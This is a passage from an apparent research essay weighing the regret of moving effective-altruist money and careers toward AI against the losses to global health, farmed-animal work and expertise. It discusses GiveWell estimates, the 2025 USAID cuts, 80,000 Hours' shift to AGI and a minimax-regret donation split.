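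The round figure of $5,000 per life is close to GiveWell's overall results. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million directed to charities in the year to January 2026, which GiveWell expects to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 each, though some of the money paid for things other than preventing deaths. At GiveWell's current figure for nets, $5,500, about 91,000 lives would be lost if none of the withdrawn money were replaced, and about 55,000 if 40% were.

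These averages overstate the harm from a withdrawal of this size. In GiveWell's example, a charity can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving a life for every $5,000, and another $2 million in areas with less malaria, at $8,000 per life. The overall average is about $6,700 per life, but if the charity loses a little funding, it cuts back in the $8,000 areas.

GiveWell compares the good its grants do with the good done by giving cash to people living on about $2.15 a day. According to GiveWell (2026), the average dollar it granted in 2025 did about 16 times as much good as cash, when its funding bar was 8 times. GiveWell has since lowered the bar to 6, which it expected to add almost $100 million a year in grants, so losing $100 million a year would remove roughly the grants between 6 and 8. If an average grant, at 16, saves a life for $5,000, a grant at 7 saves one for about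 $11,400. This conversion is crude because GiveWell's scores also count benefits other than survival.

| Cost per death averted | No replacement | 40% replaced | 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,500 (vitamin A) | 143,000 | 86,000 | 29,000 |
| $5,000 (round figure) | 100,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| $5,500 (nets) | 91,000 | 55,000 | 18,000 |
| $11,400 (grants just above the bar) | 44,000 | 26,000 | 9,000 |

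Using the cost of the last grants instead of the average reduces the estimated loss by more than half, a bigger reduction than assuming 40% of the money is replaced. This holds only if the withdrawal is small compared with the total. If donors withdrew $500 million a year, GiveWell would have to drop many grants well above its bar, and the loss per dollar would move back towards the average.

Subtracting another 40% for replacement may count the same replacement twice, because GiveWell's cost per death already allows for the behaviour of other funders, as in the example of the $3,000 donation. Replacement can also take money from other care. If a health ministry buys the missing nets by hiring fewer midwives, the nets save the same number of children but some mothers and babies go without care.

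Beneficiaries may also not be affected immediately when a donor stops giving. GiveWell started its 2025 year with $413 million available, enough for nearly all the grants it approved that year. It then raised $616 million, much more than it directed to charities. If a donor left in 2025 but soon returned and made up the missed donations, few people might have died as a result, but this reasoning would not apply to a donor who stayed away for five years.

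These figures measure what the health programmes lose. The donor's regret is that loss minus whatever the AI work is still worth on a long timeline.

### Final, delayed and compounding losses

No later donation or medical advance can undo a child's death. If timelines are long, the usual estimate of this loss is more accurate, because the child would probably have lived for decades in a world much like the present one.

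Some losses are only delays. A poor family that receives a cash grant two years late goes without the money in the meantime but can then use it as it would have before. Delays in health care are usually worse. In early 2025, GiveWell's malaria team paused an investigation of net campaigns that would have reached perhaps 2 million young children, because it needed the staff to prepare for gaps left by cuts in American aid. In GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), the team's Alex Bowles thought the pause had been the right decision but that it was delaying campaigns. The nets may still arrive, but too late for any child who catches fatal malaria in the meantime.

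When a growing programme is delayed, beneficiaries lose more than the treatments it would have provided during the delay. A programme might treat 100,000 children in its first year and double every year until it reaches its full size of 1.6 million in the fifth. If it starts two years late, it misses only 300,000 treatments in those two years, but it is also smaller in every later year until it catches up in the seventh year of the original schedule. By then it has provided 3.2 million fewer treatments, as many as it would provide in two years at full size.

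Programmes can also depend on each other. Coefficient Giving describes a $6.3 million grant to give infants in Burkina Faso azithromycin, an antibiotic that reduced child deaths by about 14% in a large trial. Health workers will deliver it during existing vitamin A campaigns, which keeps the cost low. If donors let those campaigns lapse, the antibiotic would become more expensive to deliver or might not reach the children. An estimate that counted only the lives saved by vitamin A would leave out this loss.

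Compounding losses are the hardest to estimate, because many new programmes fail and nobody knows which ones would have grown. An estimate should still include some value for the programmes that would have succeeded, without counting every small charity that loses a grant as a lost vaccination campaign.

### Farmed animals

Donations help hens less directly than they help children with malaria. A donation for hens pays campaigners to persuade a company to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The hens benefit only if the company keeps its promise, its suppliers change their barns, and the new conditions are better for the hens.

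Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. At that rate, withdrawing $10 million a year for five years would leave between 450 million and 6 billion years of chicken life unimproved. If other donors replaced 40% of the money, the range would be 270 million to 3.6 billion years.

Today's loss is probably smaller than that, because campaigners tend to win over the easiest companies first. If the next dollar achieves a tenth as much as the average one did, the loss is 45 million to 600 million years without replacement, or 27 million to 360 million with it. The tenth is an illustrative guess, and the right fraction could easily be higher or lower.

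These numbers can't be compared directly with the number of children's lives, because a campaign that affects a year of a hen's life doesn't add a year to it. A hen outside a cage can walk and spread her wings, but she may still live in a crowded barn and die in a slaughterhouse. How much good the change does depends on how badly hens suffer in cages, how much of that suffering the new barn prevents, and how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. Two donors who accept the same range of chicken-years could disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much good the change does.

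Most of the loss would come from delayed reforms. If a company that buys eggs from 1 million hens gives up cages in 2031 instead of 2026, hens spend a combined 5 million extra years in cages. Egg producers usually slaughter hens before they are two or three years old, so almost none of those caged in 2026 will be alive in 2031. The loss is permanent for those hens, even if advocates think of it as temporary because the reform still happens.

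A missed campaign can also have effects long after the money returns. A farmer who builds new cages in 2028 because no buyer has asked for anything else has a reason to use them until they wear out, perhaps for twenty years. Campaigners who come back in 2031 then have to persuade the farmer to scrap working equipment, when in 2028 they could have changed what the farmer bought. This matters only if AI is slow to change farming, because the new cages will be empty anyway if very cheap meat and egg substitutes close the farms in 2032.

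### The aid cuts of 2025

The American foreign aid cuts of 2025, which were unrelated to AI timelines, show what can happen when a funder leaves suddenly. In January, the Trump administration suspended most foreign aid, and in March it announced that it would cancel 83% of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Elie Hassenfeld, who heads GiveWell, expected American health aid to fall by about half, from $12 billion a year to $6 billion. That drop is sixty times the size of the hypothetical withdrawal above, so the death toll from the cuts is no guide to how many deaths effective altruists could cause by changing their priorities.

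The best-known estimate of the toll comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (*The Lancet*, 2025). They grouped 133 countries by how much USAID money each received per person per year, from under $2 to over $7. Using data from 2001 to 2021, they built a statistical model to estimate how a country's death rate changed with its funding, allowing for differences in income, sanitation, education and health care. High funding went with a 15% lower overall death rate and a 32% lower rate among children under five. As a check, they looked at deaths from injuries, which most aid should not affect, and found no significant link with funding.

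Next, they simulated one future in which USAID funding stayed at its 2023 level and another in which it fell by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026. The second had about 14 million more deaths by 2030 (uncertainty interval 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among young children.

Critics have attacked both the size of the number and the method behind it. Aaron Brown, a statistician at New York University, called the claim "patently absurd", according to The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*. *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on LessWrong, is more detailed. The researchers had not published their code or assembled data, so the post's author built a simpler version without the control variables. Higher spending was associated with fewer deaths in some versions, but the link lost statistical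 significance when the author grouped countries separately for each year or used a different model that allows for more variation in deaths. The author suspected that the researchers had chosen the settings that gave strong results.

A commenter replied that a simpler test with no controls has less power to detect a real effect, so we should expect mixed results. The author answered that adding controls without thinking about cause and effect can distort a result as easily as improve it. Both points are sound, and only the original data and code could show which matters more here. Cavalcanti and colleagues warn that their study is not definitive evidence that the funding caused the lower death rates.

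The cost per life implied by the study's projection helps test whether the projection is absurd. USAID managed over $35 billion in 2024, and the study projects about 2.45 million extra deaths a year without that money. That is about $14,000 per death, well above GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life. The projection could therefore be right even if American aid was not extraordinarily efficient, though much of the money went to purposes other than saving lives.

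The greater weakness of the 14 million figure is that it describes a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge, and events have been less extreme, with some funding resumed. The Center for Global Development (2025), a research organisation in Washington, reported in December that the cuts had taken only $500 million from a global health budget of $10 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, though actual spending had fallen by more than that. It divided the fall in spending by the estimated cost of saving a life, $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. This gave about 500,000 deaths a year when spending was compared with 2023, and about 1 million when it was compared with 2024. Using new commitments instead of spending gave a range of 670,000 to 1.6 million.

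The choice of scenario makes a similar difference to later projections. Collins (2026), in *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, reports on a study of 93 countries and of aid from all donors. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* reports an analysis of 93 countries that projects 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if aid shrinks by 11% a year. All of these figures come from models. The Center for Global Development calls any estimate of lives lost "guesswork" until there are surveys and monitoring data, and the cuts damaged the systems that collect those data.

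The cuts provide some evidence about replacement. Nigeria's lawmakers quickly added $200 million to the health budget, while American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million. That is 40% replacement, the same as in the hypothetical case, and the Center for Global Development considers Nigeria's response exceptional for a country at its income level. Other rich countries were also cutting aid. Philanthropists could replace $100 million more easily than several billion, but a donor who assumes that someone else will replace their money should have a particular funder in mind.

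### Why replacement money became more valuable

Before the cuts, GiveWell had not funded some of the most cost-effective health programmes because the American government was already paying for them. When that money stopped, other donors could fund work that was better than their usual next grant.

Sometimes a small grant could also keep a much larger investment from being wasted. Each year, health workers in parts of Africa give children malaria medicine during the rainy months. In spring 2025, most of the medicine for several American-funded campaigns had already been bought, but GiveWell found that nobody was paying for supplies, staff and training. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* (2025) describes about $3.2 million in support for preparations in six countries. American funding resumed in time everywhere except Cameroon, where GiveWell made a further grant to run the campaign.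 If the preparations had stopped, the campaigns might have missed the malaria season with the medicine still in storage.

Filling other gaps was less cost-effective. In Somalia, clinics and mobile teams had closed or cut their services, and a $3 million grant helped restore them. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports GiveWell's estimate that the grant will avert more than 550 deaths. That is about $5,500 per death averted, the same as an average grant for nets.

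It was also hard to tell which gaps were real. Many of the gaps Bowles's team had prepared for never appeared, because the funding resumed. GiveWell made 25 grants in direct response to the cuts in 2025, worth about $53 million, and had granted about $50 million more by the middle of 2026. These sums are tiny compared with a fall of $6 billion a year, partly because GiveWell needed not only money but also staff to find out what had stopped and information from people who had often lost their jobs.

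The aid cuts increased what beneficiaries lost when a donor moved to AI in early 2025. Few people could have predicted the cuts when they made their plans, so this is mostly ex post regret. Someone deciding now can take them into account. GiveWell (2025) expected needs to keep growing as the effects of the cuts accumulate. But it has also lowered its funding bar, so the least cost-effective grants it makes today do less good per dollar than the least cost-effective ones did a year ago.

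### Slower growth and withdrawal

Defenders of the reorientation can reply that none of this has happened in effective altruism. GiveWell directed 8% more money in 2025 than in 2024, and Coefficient Giving has since promised $1 billion. If the shift to AI has diverted money from global health, it has only slowed the growth in funding.

The reply is right that slower growth does less damage than withdrawal. Existing programmes carry on, whereas when a funder withdraws, clinics close, trained staff leave and medicine can go to waste. The grants that go unmade are also the least cost-effective ones, so fewer people die for each missing dollar. Many people would add that taking a bed net away from a child is worse than never providing it.

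Slower growth can still lead to deaths. Suppose a health budget grows from $400 million to $430 million when it could have grown to $500 million. At $11,400 per death averted, the missing $70 million would have saved about 6,000 people. If the estimates are right, those people die even though nobody has lost a service and nobody can identify them. The losses can also compound, because new and expanding programmes depend on growth.

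IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) reports that observers expect tens of billions of dollars of AI wealth to go to charity, some of it to global health. This money would limit how long the slower growth lasts and could allow delayed programmes to start. But if it arrives, withholding a dollar in 2026 would lead to more deaths than withholding one in 2031, for the same reason that Coefficient Giving is spending early.

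## What organisations and careers lose, and whether it can be rebuilt

If AI wealth reaches global health in the 2030s, charities will need experienced people to spend it. A donor can restore a budget in a week, but charities can't quickly replace programme directors with ten years' experience if too few people entered the field ten years earlier. 80,000 Hours has unusual influence over who enters which field. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved in EA, a higher share than for anything else, according to 80,000 Hours (2025).

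### The bet at 80,000 Hours

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people work on AGI. Its chief executive, Bowerman (2025), gave three reasons in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*: AGI by 2030 was plausible, governments had not yet settled the rules for it, and few people were working on its risks. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the main change was how much of its other work would continue.

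| Programme | Plan after the change |
|---|---|
| Articles | No new ones on subjects unrelated to AI for the foreseeable future; old ones stay online with less prominence |
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years |
| Career advice calls | A higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI |
| Job board | Fewer roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, with more automation and more reliance on evaluators such as GiveWell |
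| Headhunting for employers | No change, because it already focused on AI |

80,000 Hours also planned to do less to build the EA movement and to do almost no research into careers outside AI. Bowerman acknowledged that this would make other areas more neglected. The organisation was "taking a bet" that might not work out, but Bowerman thought the decision was right given what was known at the time. Most of the critics who replied were worried about the downsides.

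Rockwell, a commenter, found the new direction convincing and objected only to giving up the old one. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years refining its advice and earning people's trust and a high place in search results. Rockwell thought newer and smaller projects could not fill the gap in the short term, and wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name for a slimmed-down general service and start the AI work under a new name.

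Romain Barbe described finding EA through the site while looking for a career that did good. Barbe would have skipped a site about AI, but later came to see existential risk as a top priority, translated the career guide into French, and helped to found a French fundraising organisation that will probably pay for several AI jobs. If Barbe's story is common, a narrower entry point could also mean fewer recruits for AI safety.

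Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that the website did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was, and that they wanted to be honest about it. Fenwick thought the downsides were "less stark" than Rockwell did, because the career guide would remain central and would still help readers compare causes for themselves. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, added that building a separate site would take a lot of time and work when the shift was urgent.

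The point about honesty is a good one, since some student organisers already felt uneasy sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for general advice when they knew it leaned towards AI. But Koehler's point about time also supports Rockwell. If an established organisation with dozens of staff could not quickly build an audience for a second site, a small charity would find it even harder to replace the original one. A new name was also no great obstacle, at least in video. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a separate YouTube channel about AI, and within about two months it had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as the main channel.

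The organisation has since grown and kept its focus on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports 50 staff, up from about 37 in 2024, and around 181 new placements through the job board. Website visits fell, but the organisation attributes this mainly to a cut in marketing, so the drop is poor evidence that the narrower focus drove readers away. The latest edition of the career guide has two new chapters on AI. In May, 80,000 Hours (2026) confirmed its focus on AI and called itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its strategy if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

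As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* listed no review of its 2026 work. The earlier reviews don't show how many people would have gone into malaria or animal work without the change, and Rockwell's objection depends on that number.

### Expertise

When an organisation stops a line of work, the people who know how to do it find other jobs, and the longer the pause lasts, the fewer of them can come back. 80,000 Hours, for example, started a headhunting programme in 2018 that gave employers lists of promising candidates. It paused the programme in January 2021 because early data suggested that advice calls were more cost-effective, and because the team was too small for so many programmes. It restarted headhunting in 2023, partly because staff had come to think that transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon. By mid-2025 the new programme had carried out 491 searches,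 which had contributed to 24 known placements.

That pause seems to have done little lasting damage. The rest of the organisation carried on, and its network of potential candidates kept growing. A charity that closes altogether has no such network if it later reopens.

Rebuilding takes longer when an organisation has to find and train new staff. Even with a well-known name, 80,000 Hours took two years to expand its advice service fivefold, from 284 calls in 2020 to 1,423 in 2022. Koehler blames some of its slow hiring on several changes of chief executive within a few years, which left its strategy uncertain. Turning to AI in 2025 and back again in 2031 could slow hiring for the same reason.

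A whole field takes even longer to build. Ord recalls in his Forethought essay that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

It is hard to find an organisation that has clearly shrunk because of AI timelines. After the MacArthur Foundation withdrew from nuclear security, specialists had five years to find other work before the effort to revive private funding, but AI had little to do with MacArthur's withdrawal. ALLFED and the other catastrophe researchers who cut back are more likely examples, but nobody has shown that AI was the cause.

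The damage also depends on whether anyone outside EA employs the same kind of expert. Universities and health ministries train malaria specialists whatever effective altruists do, so a malaria charity that closes in 2026 could hire again in 2032. Far fewer people elsewhere study how to feed the world after a nuclear winter. If a team working on that problem breaks up, much of what it knows but hasn't published may be lost.

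### Recruitment into other causes

After the announcement, Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for career advice and wasn't sure where to send them instead. Other commenters suggested Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which advises people across many causes. One organiser's group had started giving career advice itself.

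Jason, a commenter, argued that career advice, unlike a university's EA group, is not a natural monopoly, so another organisation can advise on other causes if people want that advice and funders will pay for it. That is probably right over several years, but nobody was ready to take over in March 2025. Zachary Robinson wanted a general service to exist but said that the Centre for Effective Altruism lacked the staff to run one, and hoped that Probably Good would. Probably Good had only just announced that it was restarting its advice calls.

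Jason's view looks stronger a year later. Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) reports growth that few people in the original discussion seemed to expect. But an organisation that grows tenfold from a small base can still be much smaller than 80,000 Hours, which makes about 1,400 advice calls a year. Koehler guessed that 80,000 Hours would contribute "at least slightly" less to EA's growth after the change, but hoped that it would attract new people, including older ones who had found its previous material less appealing.

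Even a temporary gap in recruitment can have lasting effects. Suppose that half as many people as usual enter animal advocacy between 2026 and 2030, and recruitment then recovers. In 2036, advocacy groups would have plenty of newcomers but only about half the usual number of people with five to ten years' experience. They could promote people early or hire from other fields, but they could not fully replace the missing group until about 2041.

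### Careers that suit only short timelines

Koehler wrote that 80,000 Hours would tell its readers that a career plan that depends on fast AI progress is a bet that might fail. A person has only one career and can't divide it among several bets the way a foundation can divide its money. Much of that career may be over by the time the result is clear.

Ord lists several kinds of work that can do a lot of good but take years to produce results, including doing a PhD, founding an organisation and rising through a government department. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive by 2030 has reason to avoid all of these. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, that person will lack the doctorate or seniority that would have made them more useful, which will hurt AI safety as much as any other cause. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce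 results, it is still their best option about half the time after considering them.

Some skills will also go out of date. Ord observed in March 2026 that transformers, the design behind today's language models, had not existed nine years earlier. A researcher who becomes an expert on the quirks of current models may find that nobody uses anything like them in 2035. If a lobbyist's main asset is knowing the officials in one American administration, that asset could lose most of its value at the next election. But someone who learned statistics or how to manage a team could use those skills in another cause, or on whatever kind of AI eventually arrives.

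Age affects how much a person can recover. A student who leaves university at 20 for an AI safety job can usually return at 25, but a doctor who gives up a senior post in a health ministry at 45 may never get it back. The doctor may also have more to contribute straight away, so the people with the most to lose are sometimes those whose move would be most valuable if timelines are short.

Urgent work can also be hard to sustain. Ord writes that people are in a race against AI timelines without knowing whether it is "a sprint or a marathon". One commenter under the 80,000 Hours announcement had decided against AI safety work partly because it would be too stressful. Others may accept that strain because they expect it to last three years. If it lasts fifteen, some of them will burn out and leave, and both AI safety and their old cause will have lost their work.

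### Public credibility

Ord's worry about *AI 2027* applies to any forecast that names a year. He thinks most people treat the year as the moment "they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He also imagines a 2035 in which people working on AI risk have lost much of their influence because years have passed without the transformation they talked about. The damage would then be greatest when transformative AI was getting close.

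Håkon Harnes asked 80,000 Hours what would happen to its credibility if AI reached a plateau. Koehler answered that "our reputation might suffer", which would probably make the organisation less effective, but that a plateau would be better for the world. More time to prepare for AI would be valuable, but the damage to 80,000 Hours' reputation would also hurt people who never made a forecast. An EA student group that raises money for bed nets could lose members because of something 80,000 Hours said about AGI.

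Siebe Rozendal pointed out that people rarely mention how much credibility EA would gain if short timelines proved right. That is a fair criticism, but EA would have little time to use this credibility if transformative AI arrived on schedule, whereas a damaged reputation could be a problem for many years if AI came late.

80,000 Hours is more exposed to short timelines proving wrong than its careful wording suggests. The first long video on its new channel was about *AI 2027*, and it had 5.1 million views by the time of the 2025 review. The organisation's own estimate has been less dramatic. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and now refers to AGI "within the next decade". A footnote explains that staff had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they didn't give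 either period more than a 50% chance. The explanation is candid, but far fewer people will read it than watched the video.

The closest precedent is EA's recovery from the collapse of FTX in 2022. Koehler thinks EA went through "a bit of a fallow period" afterwards and is now back, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes began to grow again after about two years of decline. A failed forecast might be easier to forgive than a fraud, because a forecaster can be wrong without being dishonest. But it could also do more lasting harm to a movement whose main claim to trust is its careful thinking about evidence. A late AI transition could also disappoint people again every year, whereas FTX collapsed within days.

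### Keeping a small programme alive

An organisation can avoid some of these losses by keeping enough of its old work going to expand it later. This preserves option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more.

Suppose a careers programme for global health costs $1 million a year and does $2 million worth of good, so its net value is $1 million a year. Its managers want to move the money to AI for five years and then reconsider. They could close the programme, or spend $100,000 a year on a skeleton version with one adviser who maintains its contacts and job board.

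If AI has transformed the world after five years, we assume neither version is of any further use. If it hasn't, the managers will want the full programme for the next five years. If they kept the skeleton, they can expand it immediately and gain $5 million, less the $500,000 they spent maintaining it. If they didn't, they need three years to rebuild, during which costs and benefits cancel out, so they gain only $2 million.

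| Choice in the first period | AI arrives within five years | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Close the programme | $0 | $2 million |
| Keep the skeleton | −$0.5 million | $4.5 million |

The skeleton costs $500,000 and adds $3 million if AI is late, so it is worth keeping if the chance of a late arrival is more than 1 in 6. That assumes a dollar would do as much good in the careers programme as in AI safety. If the managers think a dollar would do three times as much good in AI safety, the $500,000 would do as much good there as $1.5 million in the careers programme, and the chance of a late arrival has to be more than 1 in 2. If they think it would do six times as much, they should close the programme however likely a late arrival is.

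The case for keeping a skeleton also depends on how long rebuilding would take. If the managers could rebuild the programme in one year instead of three, the skeleton would add only $1 million. Keeping it would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a late arrival were more than 1 in 2, even if a dollar did equal good in either place. Option value is therefore a better argument for preserving rare expertise than a service that any competent charity could set up again.

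80,000 Hours still has its old articles, some advice calls for people interested in other causes, and a job board that covers those causes. The board takes little staff time to keep. Over two years, 80,000 Hours more than halved the time needed to run it while doubling the number of clicks on jobs. But the organisation has given up almost all of its research into other careers, which would take longer to rebuild. Articles go out of date, and updating them requires someone who knows which malaria or animal charities are worth joining.

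Handing that work to someone else would have been another way to preserve it. When a commenter suggested this, Fenwick replied that 80,000 Hours had no separate section to hand over, because it had been moving towards AI for many years.

### Promising in advance to return

An organisation that concentrates on AI may become less willing to move away from it, and keeping a programme alive is pointless if nobody will ever choose to expand it. One supporter of 80,000 Hours' shift towards AI expected it to make the organisation more attractive to people who know and care a lot about AI. By 2031, such people could make up most of the staff, and returning to a wider focus might mean giving up the work they had joined to do. A critic noted that the organisation's podcast had rarely invited guests who could make a serious case against its view of AGI. Inviting them would be an easy way to help the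 staff notice if they were wrong.

A commenter called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to a broader focus if short timelines proved wrong. For example, it might do so if annual investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if AI had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. A public promise would reassure people working on other causes that the focus on AI would not become permanent.

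80,000 Hours had already said that it would need strong reasons to change course, but that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. It gave two broad examples, new information about the likely course of AI and about how much good the strategy was doing. Another commenter asked when the signs would be ready, whether the organisation would publish them, and what probability it put on the decision being wrong. By early April 2025, no staff member had replied in the discussion to these questions or to the proposal. The May 2026 strategy includes a promise to follow the evidence but no dated milestones.

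One difficulty with such a promise is that people can disagree about whether AI has met the milestone. The announcement cited a Metaculus forecast of AGI, and David Mathers objected that an AI could meet the forecast's definition by passing certain tests and assembling a model car, even if it couldn't do a job that lasted weeks. Bowerman agreed that it was a "mediocre proxy". 80,000 Hours instead internally defined AGI as AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. People could still honestly disagree in 2030 about whether AI had met that definition.

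A financial milestone is easier to measure but may not indicate how close AGI is. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimated that the industry would invest perhaps $600 billion in AI that year. Investment could continue on that scale with AGI still ten years away if customers found the products useful enough. It could also collapse because of a recession unrelated to AI's abilities.

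A milestone that depends on expert opinion could make an organisation change course too often. In October 2025, many people thought AI agents were too unreliable to use. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, prepared a video on why timelines had lengthened, but new coding agents had changed opinion before it came out. By July, his own timelines had shortened by about a year. If 80,000 Hours had promised to return to its earlier causes when experts became more sceptical, it might have started hiring malaria advisers that winter and regretted it by spring.

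The other difficulty is that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive may persist. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to be resolved until "the events are upon us". His March forecast gave a 20% chance of arrival within five years and a 50% chance by 2038. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2031, the same forecast implies a 37.5% chance over the following seven years, which is slightly more per year than before. Someone who moved into AI work because of the 20% chance would then have little reason to move back. Staff at 80,000 Hours would be in a similar position in 2030, since they already think arrival is more likely in the five years after that date than before it.

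That calculation assumes that the only thing anyone learns in the meantime is that AI hasn't arrived. Wiblin expects that by 2030 AI companies will be buying so large a share of the world's chips that they can't keep increasing their computing power as quickly. If progress slowed then, and AI was still bad at work without clear instructions or automatic checks, long timelines would become much more likely. As a possible test of such work, Wiblin points to Andon Labs, which has put AI managers in charge of a real café and a shop. If such businesses made a profit in competition with human managers, Wiblin would see it as a sign that AGI was close. People could still argue about what a profit proved, but it would be harder to reinterpret than a benchmark score.

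80,000 Hours could also promise to restore some of its general advice if, by 2028, far fewer people are starting careers in global health and animal welfare and neither Probably Good nor anyone else has filled the gap. Fenwick said the staff would look out for unexpected downsides, and some of these can be counted, including this one. The staff could keep the promise without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

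## Comparing the regret of moving with the regret of staying

Donors who stay with proven causes also risk regret, because transformative AI could arrive while safety work is short of money. To compare this risk with that of moving too early, a donor has to estimate how much good each kind of work does on each timeline. Nobody has measured this, so a worked example has to use invented numbers.

### The regret table

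Suppose a donor has 100 units of money. Timelines are short if transformative AI arrives within five years, and long if it arrives later. A unit spent on proven causes does 1 unit of good if timelines are long, but 0.6 if they are short, because AI may soon end the lives that the money saves or solve the same problems anyway. A unit spent on AI work does 3 units of good if timelines are short, but only 0.4 if they are long, because much of the work will be out of date before anyone needs it.

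| Where all 100 units go | Good done if short | Good done if long | Regret if short | Regret if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 300 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Proven causes | 60 | 100 | 240 | 0 |

If timelines prove long, a donor who moved everything has done 40 units of good instead of 100, a regret of 60. If they prove short, a donor who moved nothing has done 60 instead of 300, a regret of 240. If each unit represents $1 million and saving a life costs about $5,000, those regrets are equivalent to 12,000 and 48,000 lives.

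The regret of staying is four times as large, but it may also be much less likely. Let *p* be the probability of short timelines. Each unit moved to AI gains 2.4 if timelines are short and loses 0.6 if they are long, so moving has the higher expected value when

2.4*p* > 0.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.6 / (0.6 + 2.4) = 20%.

In general, the threshold is the gap between the two kinds of work if timelines are long, divided by the sum of that gap and the gap if timelines are short.

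In his March essay for Forethought, Ord gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Someone who accepted that forecast and these values would have no reason to prefer either choice. Kokotajlo at the time gave AI at the level of top experts about a 50% chance of arriving over the same period. At 50%, moving everything would do 170 units of good on average and staying would do 80.

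### Limiting the worst regret

A donor who doesn't trust any estimate of *p* can use minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the donor has to choose all or nothing, the rule favours moving, because 60 is less than 240. Dividing the money does better. Let *x* be the share that goes to AI. If timelines prove short, the donor should have moved the rest as well, and the regret is 240(1 − *x*). If they prove long, the regret is 60*x*. A larger *x* lowers one regret and raises the other, so the worse of the two is smallest when they are equal:

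240(1 − *x*) = 60*x*, which means *x* = 80%.

The donor's regret is then 48 on either timeline. A formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives this figure as the product of the two all-or-nothing regrets divided by their sum, here 240 × 60 / 300.

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the same kind of split for a health planner who has two treatments and knows only the range of each one's benefit. The share of patients who should get the first treatment is the most by which it could beat the second, divided by the sum of that figure and the most by which the second could beat it. AI work could beat proven causes by up to 2.4 per unit and proven causes could beat AI work by up to 0.6, which again gives AI 80%. A planner who splits the patients is certain to give some of them the worse treatment,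 but avoids giving it to all of them.

This split is a kind of insurance, but a donor who thought short timelines were 50% likely would expect it to do 152 units of good, 18 fewer than moving everything. The reason for splitting isn't diminishing returns, since the table assumes that the hundredth unit does as much good as the first.

### The inputs decide the answer

If AI work does 1.2 units of good on short timelines instead of 3, the regret of staying falls from 240 to 60, the same as the regret of moving. The threshold rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6), or 50%. A donor with the same 30% estimate for short timelines would therefore move everything under the original values but nothing under these. Under minimax regret, the donor would divide the money evenly, with a worst regret of 30.

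| Good done by a unit of AI work if timelines are short | Chance of short timelines above which moving is better | Minimax-regret share for AI | Worst regret of that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 90% | 54 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 48 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 50% | 30 |
| 0.6 or less | None | 0% | 0 |

The top row applies to the commenter who argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies EA's spending on it. With the other values unchanged, the spending is justified only if AI work does at least 6 units of good on short timelines, ten times as much as proven causes. Another commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* gave a reason to think AI work could do that much good. EA has only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, and in this commenter's view nobody else is doing effective work on the problem.

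For this donor, the threshold depends more on how much value AI work keeps on long timelines than on how much AI undercuts proven causes. If AI doesn't undercut them at all, so that they do 1 unit of good on either timeline, the threshold rises only from 20% to 23%. If AI work keeps 0.8 of its value on long timelines instead of 0.4, the threshold falls to 8%, and if it keeps none, the threshold rises to 29%.

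People dispute all of these values. Forethought questions whether AI work does more good on short timelines. Delaney says the answer may depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. If a catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, which makes work on those cases more valuable. If a catastrophe is very likely, humanity survives mainly in cases where AI arrives late, and it may be better to work on those. "AI work" also covers very different projects. A commenter on Delaney's essay suggested a table with a separate row for each type of project, even if the entries were only high, medium or low.

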